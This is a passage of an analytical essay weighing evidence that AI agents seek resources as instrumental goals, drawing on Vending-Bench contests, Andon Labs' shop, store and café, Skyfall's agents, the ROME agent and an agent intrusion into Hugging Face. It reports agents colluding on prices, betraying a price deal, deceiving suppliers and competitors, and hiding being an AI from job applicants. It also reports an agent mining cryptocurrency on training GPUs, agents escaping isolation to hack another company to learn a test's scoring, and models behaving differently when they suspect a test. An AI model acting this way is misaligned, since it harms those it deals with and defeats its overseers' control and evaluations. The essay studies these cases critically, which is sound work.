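Andon Labs also runs a multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each agent still has to make money, so we can't infer from its profits whether it would seek money for another purpose. But nobody tells it to control its rivals' prices, so if it does so to raise its profits, that control is an instrumental goal.

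In its round, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price agreement that raised the price of bottled water to \$3. It also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* covers five later games, in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It did so after writing that the plan was "technically collusion". Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

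In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. According to Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, all three were buying drinks at \$1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than \$2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to \$2.14.

An agent might propose a shared price that it never intends to keep, because the proposal holds its competitors' prices up for a while. Suppose people on the street buy 90 drinks a day and always choose the cheapest machine. If all three machines charge \$2.15, each sells 30 drinks and makes a profit of \$19.50. If the agent charges \$2.14 instead, it sells all 90 and makes \$57.60 a day until the others notice.

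GPT-5.6 Sol also won the contest, though narrowly. According to TechFeed, it finished with about \$7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about \$7,000 and Kimi K3 with about \$3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Claude Opus 5 first with \$11,182, but that is its average when it runs a machine alone. The day after the contest, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed relays a report that the model had colluded with its rivals, and treats this as a challenge to Anthropic's claim. The report and the claim can both be true, because a low rate across Anthropic's own tests doesn't rule out collusion in a contest where colluding raises profits.

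The next group of models, tested in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of \$10,530, about \$2,400 more than either rival.

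These results show agents using dishonest methods that nobody asked for, which is relevant to how far an agent would go. They are weaker evidence about what agents would do with real suppliers. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and may reward promises that a real company would never believe, making dishonesty more profitable than it might be elsewhere. The instruction to make as much money as possible also encourages such behaviour, much as the first of Hoscilowicz's endings does.

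Andon Labs could use the same street to test whether agents are inclined to acquire resources, by giving them different goals. One agent might have to keep its machine stocked for a year, another to sell the healthiest food it can, and a third to find out which drinks people like. If all three built up large cash reserves or tried to control their neighbours' prices, that would support the claim that agents pursue resources as a means to their goals much better than any leaderboard score does.

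### Models that recognise a test

A simulation can mislead researchers if the agent works out that it is in one. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which cites a post by Andon Labs. The model wrote that it remembered the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and a test question when a customer complained. It bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

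The model was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt. But because of its caution, the score may underestimate how much it could earn from suppliers it trusted. A model that has memorized the paper's formula for customer demand could instead use it to set better prices, and its score would then overestimate its business skill.

Tests of inclination have a different weakness, which is that an agent that suspects it is being tested may act more safely or more ruthlessly than it would in real work. It may leave a resource alone because it expects somebody to be checking. In one of the blocked tasks in *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." An agent may also be more willing to fix prices in a simulation because it thinks nothing there is real.

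Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their records for signs that the agent suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. The agent took no shortcut in ten of these and took one in the other. Eleven cases are too few to change the overall rate much, but the search could only find suspicions that a model had put into readable text, and some providers encrypt part of their models' reasoning. The monitored condition provides only limited reassurance. If the agents had been behaving well mainly for an audience, we might expect fewer shortcuts with monitoring, but there were six with it and four without. However, an agent that suspected a test would have assumed that somebody was watching in both conditions.

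## What has been seen in real use

An agent that treats a simulated business as a test may behave differently when the business is real. Since 2025, several companies have given agents real money, real customers and in some cases real employees. We can learn a good deal from their reports about how well agents earn and keep money, but much less about whether an agent would seek money as a means to some other goal, because nearly all of these agents were told to run a business. A few incidents in which agents used or broke into computers without being asked are more direct evidence on that question.

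### A shop in an office

Early in 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from that June, covers about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. Anthropic presented the shop as a test of how well an AI system can manage and acquire economic resources. Claudius chose the products, looked for wholesalers, set prices and took requests over Slack. People supplied the money and stocked the shelves.

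Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving steep discounts and selling tungsten cubes for much less than it had paid for them. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. An agent that cared only about its bank balance would have refused the discounts. Claudius seems to have given more weight to the people asking for them, so its assigned goal was a poor guide to its behavior.

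We couldn't have learned much about hoarding from the shop either. Willison's *Project Vend* reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs told Claudius to make a profit, warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it not to order far more than about 30 of each product. If it had kept a modest stock, we wouldn't know whether it saw no use for more or was just following the limit.

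The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which the company described that December, went better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* credits newer models and better tools with making the shop profitable, but adds that people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. CalcSnippets, a second-hand source, cites Anthropic as saying that discounts fell by roughly 80% after the company added a second agent as chief executive. The same source, also citing Anthropic, reports that the shop took \$408.75 on one day, 208% of its target, but had reached only \$2,649.20 of a \$15,000 target for the quarter. The sales figures are revenue, so they don't show profit. Because the models, tools and management all changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more capable model.

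Another of the machines was in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore says the giveaway included a PlayStation 5. In the terms of the workshop example, an agent that is easily persuaded to give away its stock faces a high daily chance of loss, so it has little reason to build anything up.

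In April 2026, Anthropic tried a different arrangement in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for its employees. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports that 69 employees took part and that the agents closed 186 deals worth about \$4,000 in total. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel and found clear differences in how well the agents did, but the participants couldn't detect them. An agent that bargains slightly better could therefore gradually gain resources without breaking a rule or drawing attention. One agent also used its own money to buy 19 ping-pong balls, which is hard to explain as a means to a further goal.

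### A store and a café with staff

Andon Labs then moved on to businesses with rented premises. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease at \$7,500 a month for a store in San Francisco, Andon Market. They gave \$100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, and told it to run the business. The store opened in April 2026 and sells books that Luna chose, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

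Luna also chose the other products, the prices and the furnishings, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay because an AI agent can't legally be an employer (Fortune, 2026). People also signed the lease, provided the money and took responsibility for the workers, although Petersson describes such a business as having no human "decision-makers".

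It is less clear how much they decided after that. Commenters on the website Hacker News asked for logs that would separate the agent's decisions from people's. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a reply written in Luna's voice, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, including decisions about prices, orders, staff schedules and contact with suppliers. It refers broken tools and uncertain questions of strategy to "the Board". This division of work is plausible, but confirming it would take the logs as well as the store's own description.

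The mistakes are better documented. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes one in its title, and KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also reports problems with employee schedules and other large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, a visitor from the local news site SFGate found no customers and a store that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's headline.

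The rent explains part of the loss. Over three years it comes to \$270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget. If each worker costs \$5,000 a month and suppliers get half of every sale, the store has to sell \$35,000 of goods a month to cover rent and wages. That is about 47 customers a day spending \$25 each. A human manager might have missed that target too. Nobody ran the same store with a human in charge, so we don't know how much of the loss Luna caused.

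According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, Luna didn't tell job candidates it was an AI because it judged that this would make them less likely to take the job. It hid a fact to get a resource, in this case labour. The founders had asked Luna to run a shop, and a shop needs staff, so the hiring itself was close to an instruction, but Luna chose on its own to conceal that it was an AI. The case is mild, since the jobs and the pay were real, but it involved actual applicants rather than a language model playing the part of one.

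An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. To hire a barista, it posted the job, screened résumés, held phone interviews and made offers. Its purchases were less successful, and the baristas put the oddest ones on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Because tomatoes were going off, it also ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches.

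A list of what the two businesses own would overstate how acquisitive the agents were, because an agent investing for later would have bought a stove. The eggs are better evidence for Neyer's argument for keeping human workers, since Mona had ordinary knowledge about cooking but apparently didn't apply it to the kitchen it had.

Both businesses have lost money, which Andon Labs attributes to rent and wages. The company says the businesses have improved with each new model, but it describes the improvement as qualitative and gives no figures.

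### Pion and businesses the agents invented

Andon Labs opened the system behind these businesses to outsiders on 14 September 2026, under the name Pion. A user gives a general direction, and an agent called Andonos passes the work to other agents, which have email, a phone line, a browser, a secure computer and banking. The company had used Pion for more than a year to run its vending machines, the store, the café and some radio stations. Outsiders can join a waiting list, and some teams can get grants to test it, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026).

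Andon Labs admits that the projects on Pion still lose money. It probably means the projects taken together, since it has also said that the best models could run a vending machine profitably by the end of 2025. The admission is fairly credible because a company that wants people to use its platform has a reason to make agents look nearly ready. It has less reason to play down the agents' funny mistakes, because they attract attention and don't put off anyone who expects the next model to do better.

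Andon Labs says it does this work for safety. It wants the public, researchers and policymakers to know how far AI systems can acquire resources on their own by running businesses. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, the company worries that an AI system with the wrong goals could earn money through a business and then spend it on something else. It gives this as a reason to study such businesses, not as something its agents have done. The medicine company also earned money to spend on another purpose, but its founder had chosen that purpose and approved of it.

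In most of these projects, people had already decided what kind of business the agent would run. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* leaves that to the agents, which think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses had these results:

| Business | Sales | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −\$503 |
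| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −\$177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −\$134 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −\$104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −\$95 |
| Jolly Take | 0 | −\$81 |
| Shack Atlas | 0 | −\$30 |
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −\$18 |

Together the eight made 11 sales and lost \$1,142. All of them have websites, and several of the names suggest small services that need little money to start, which is sensible for an agent with a small budget. The software work that came first in the medicine example was similar.

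As the workshop example shows, an early loss doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is doing badly. To tell a business that is building up from one that is failing, we would need to know what the money bought. A customer list or working software can bring in sales later, unlike an advertisement that nobody clicked on. The eight businesses made 11 sales between them, so most were probably failing.

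### Three businesses that Skyfall bought

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys existing businesses and puts agents in charge of them. Its founders include Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, who earlier started Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 the company said it would spend up to \$1 million on a small software or online retail business and double the business's revenue within six months. By November it had bought three businesses, which are run by a network of agents it calls Steve-001.

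A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, and Steve plans and carries out the rest. Skyfall AI says, for example, that Steve tried several versions of a business's customer emails and adopted the ones that worked best. Steve also uses a computer model of each business to estimate what an action, such as an advertising campaign, would cost and bring in, and compares the forecast with the result.

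Stanciuc (2026) reports mixed results in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Monthly revenue at one business rose by 127.7%. At another it is still 3% below its level at the time of purchase, and Steve had been running the third for only a week. In its press release, Skyfall omits the 3% figure and says that revenue at the second business has "stabilized" after five years of decline and that new customers are arriving, which can be true even though revenue is still below its level at purchase.

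The 127.7% is hard to interpret too. The press release gives no starting figure, and it is much easier to go from \$1,000 a month to \$2,277 than from \$100,000 to \$227,700. The figure is for revenue, not profit, so the business may have spent more on advertising than it gained. It covers growth over the last quarter, but Steve had been running the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have happened before Steve took over. A new human owner who took an interest in a neglected business might also have raised its revenue. Skyfall needs startups to join its programme, so it has a reason to lead with the better of two results.

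Steve's best-known error came during a routine website update. Two agents kept passing the job back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. That change is poor evidence for Omohundro's prediction that advanced systems would try to improve themselves, because Skyfall designed Steve to revise its own code and instructions, and advertises the feature.

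Similarly, people at Skyfall, not Steve, decided to buy the businesses that Steve runs, and the company has set aside \$2 million to buy five more. To an outsider, a growing group of companies under one AI system would look much the same whether people or the system had decided to expand it. Anyone citing such growth as evidence for the pursuit claim would therefore have to find out who made that decision.

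### Training processors that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an open-source language-model agent that its developers trained mainly for programming. Part of the training was reinforcement learning on tasks in an isolated computer environment. *Let It Flow* (2025, revised January 2026), the developers' technical report on ROME, briefly describes something they hadn't expected.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted developers training an AI agent to suspicious traffic from their training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital coins. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their own records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was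 using tools and running code. In the logs, they saw that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

The developers report that the agent opened a remote connection to an outside address and diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. They say that no prompt asked for either action and that the tasks required neither. They call such behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" under reinforcement learning.

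That phrase combines two readings that don't fit together well. If the agent mined because the coins would help it achieve something, mining was an instrumental goal, and ROME did roughly what Omohundro expected of his chess robot. If mining was a side effect, the agent wasn't aiming at it. The developers' other remarks fit the second reading better. An agent rewarded for fixing a program has no obvious use for coins, which don't make the program pass its tests. It could use them only if it could spend them on something helpful before the task ended, or had a goal that would outlast the task.

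At least four explanations are compatible with the alerts, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent wanted money for a purpose of its own | The coins went to an account it could use, and it tried to spend them or planned to |
| The agent repeated something it had learned from code or from people's computer sessions | The commands resemble examples in its training data, and it ignored the coins |
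| Training strengthened the habit by accident | The agent happened to mine in some successful episodes, and did so more often later although it didn't help |
| The agent ran somebody else's malicious program | The coins went to a stranger's account, and the program came with a file the agent had downloaded |

The second explanation is quite plausible. The developers built training tasks from more than 20,000 collections of code and from computer sessions on developer forums. People mine cryptocurrency on spare graphics processors and write about how to do it. A model that has learned what people do with such processors might produce the same commands without planning to use the money.

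Training could also have reinforced the mining by accident. When a reward arrives at the end of a long episode, training can strengthen useless steps along with useful ones. If the agent mined coins and then fixed the program, it might become slightly more likely to do both again. The developers used a method that assigns credit to stretches of an episode, which should reduce this problem but might not eliminate it.

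The logs show that the agent started the steps itself, which makes a direct attack from outside less likely. A malicious program could still have caused the mining, because the agent would also have started those steps if it had installed an infected file. The developers later planted malicious files in practice tasks to teach ROME to avoid them.

Knowing where the coins went would help to separate these explanations, but the developers don't report it. They mention no receiving account, no sum and no attempt to spend anything, so their report doesn't show what the proceeds were for, or that the agent had any use for them in mind. The developers also had some reason to stress how serious the problem was, because the same report introduces the safety training they went on to develop. But a company gains little by inventing a security failure on its own servers, and the firewall alerts came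 before anyone had a theory about the agent.

ROME therefore supports the pursuit claim less than it first appears to. Without being asked, the agent took a resource that is useful for many goals, but nobody has connected this to a goal the agent had. Whoever pays for the processors faces the same bill whether an agent mines out of habit or to fund a further goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

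In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its agents could hack, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

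METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If so, they went into another company's systems to look for information that would help them do well on the test. The ROME case lacks this link to a goal. Tarsney counts information among the things that increase an agent's power, so we can treat the attack as an example of an agent seeking a resource as a means. But the resource was knowledge for one particular test, and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that the agents were gathering money or machines for later.

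OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, so breaking into computers was part of the job, though nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target. An agent asked to translate a document might never consider breaking into a computer. The agents were also reading one another's messages, so a few early decisions may have influenced hundreds of later ones. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore doesn't mean that an agent like these has a 58% chance of joining an attack. For estimating how often agents do this, the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200.

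### How often, and why

The report on ROME describes alerts that "recurred intermittently" but doesn't give a count. ROME's developers trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that they also watched a million attempts for signs of mining. The report's description would fit whether the agent mined in ten of them (0.001%) or in 10,000 (1%). The lower rate would be a curiosity, but the higher one would be a serious problem for anyone with a large data centre.

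A collection of incidents wouldn't solve this, because some behaviour is much easier to discover than others. A firewall can detect mining, but it probably wouldn't detect an agent that borrowed idle processors to finish its assigned task sooner, even though the pursuit claim predicts such borrowing more directly than it predicts mining. Suppose 1,000 agents borrow processors for their own tasks and ten mine coins, and people discover one of the borrowers and eight of the miners. Someone who read every report would conclude that agents mostly take processors to mine coins, when borrowing is a hundred times as common. Businesses have the opposite problem when they report on themselves, because they can choose which results to put first, as Skyfall can.

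Determining why an agent did something requires a controlled comparison, like the one with the computing account that was too slow to help. ROME's developers could repeat the tasks in a closed environment where mining software runs but produces no coins. If the agent kept mining at the same rate after it had a chance to learn this, money would be an unlikely motive. But nobody can repeat the Hugging Face attack on the same victim with a different scoring system.

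If ROME's developers read their logs correctly, the case shows that an agent can take computing power without a person telling it to. A single case is enough to show this, however rarely the agent did it.
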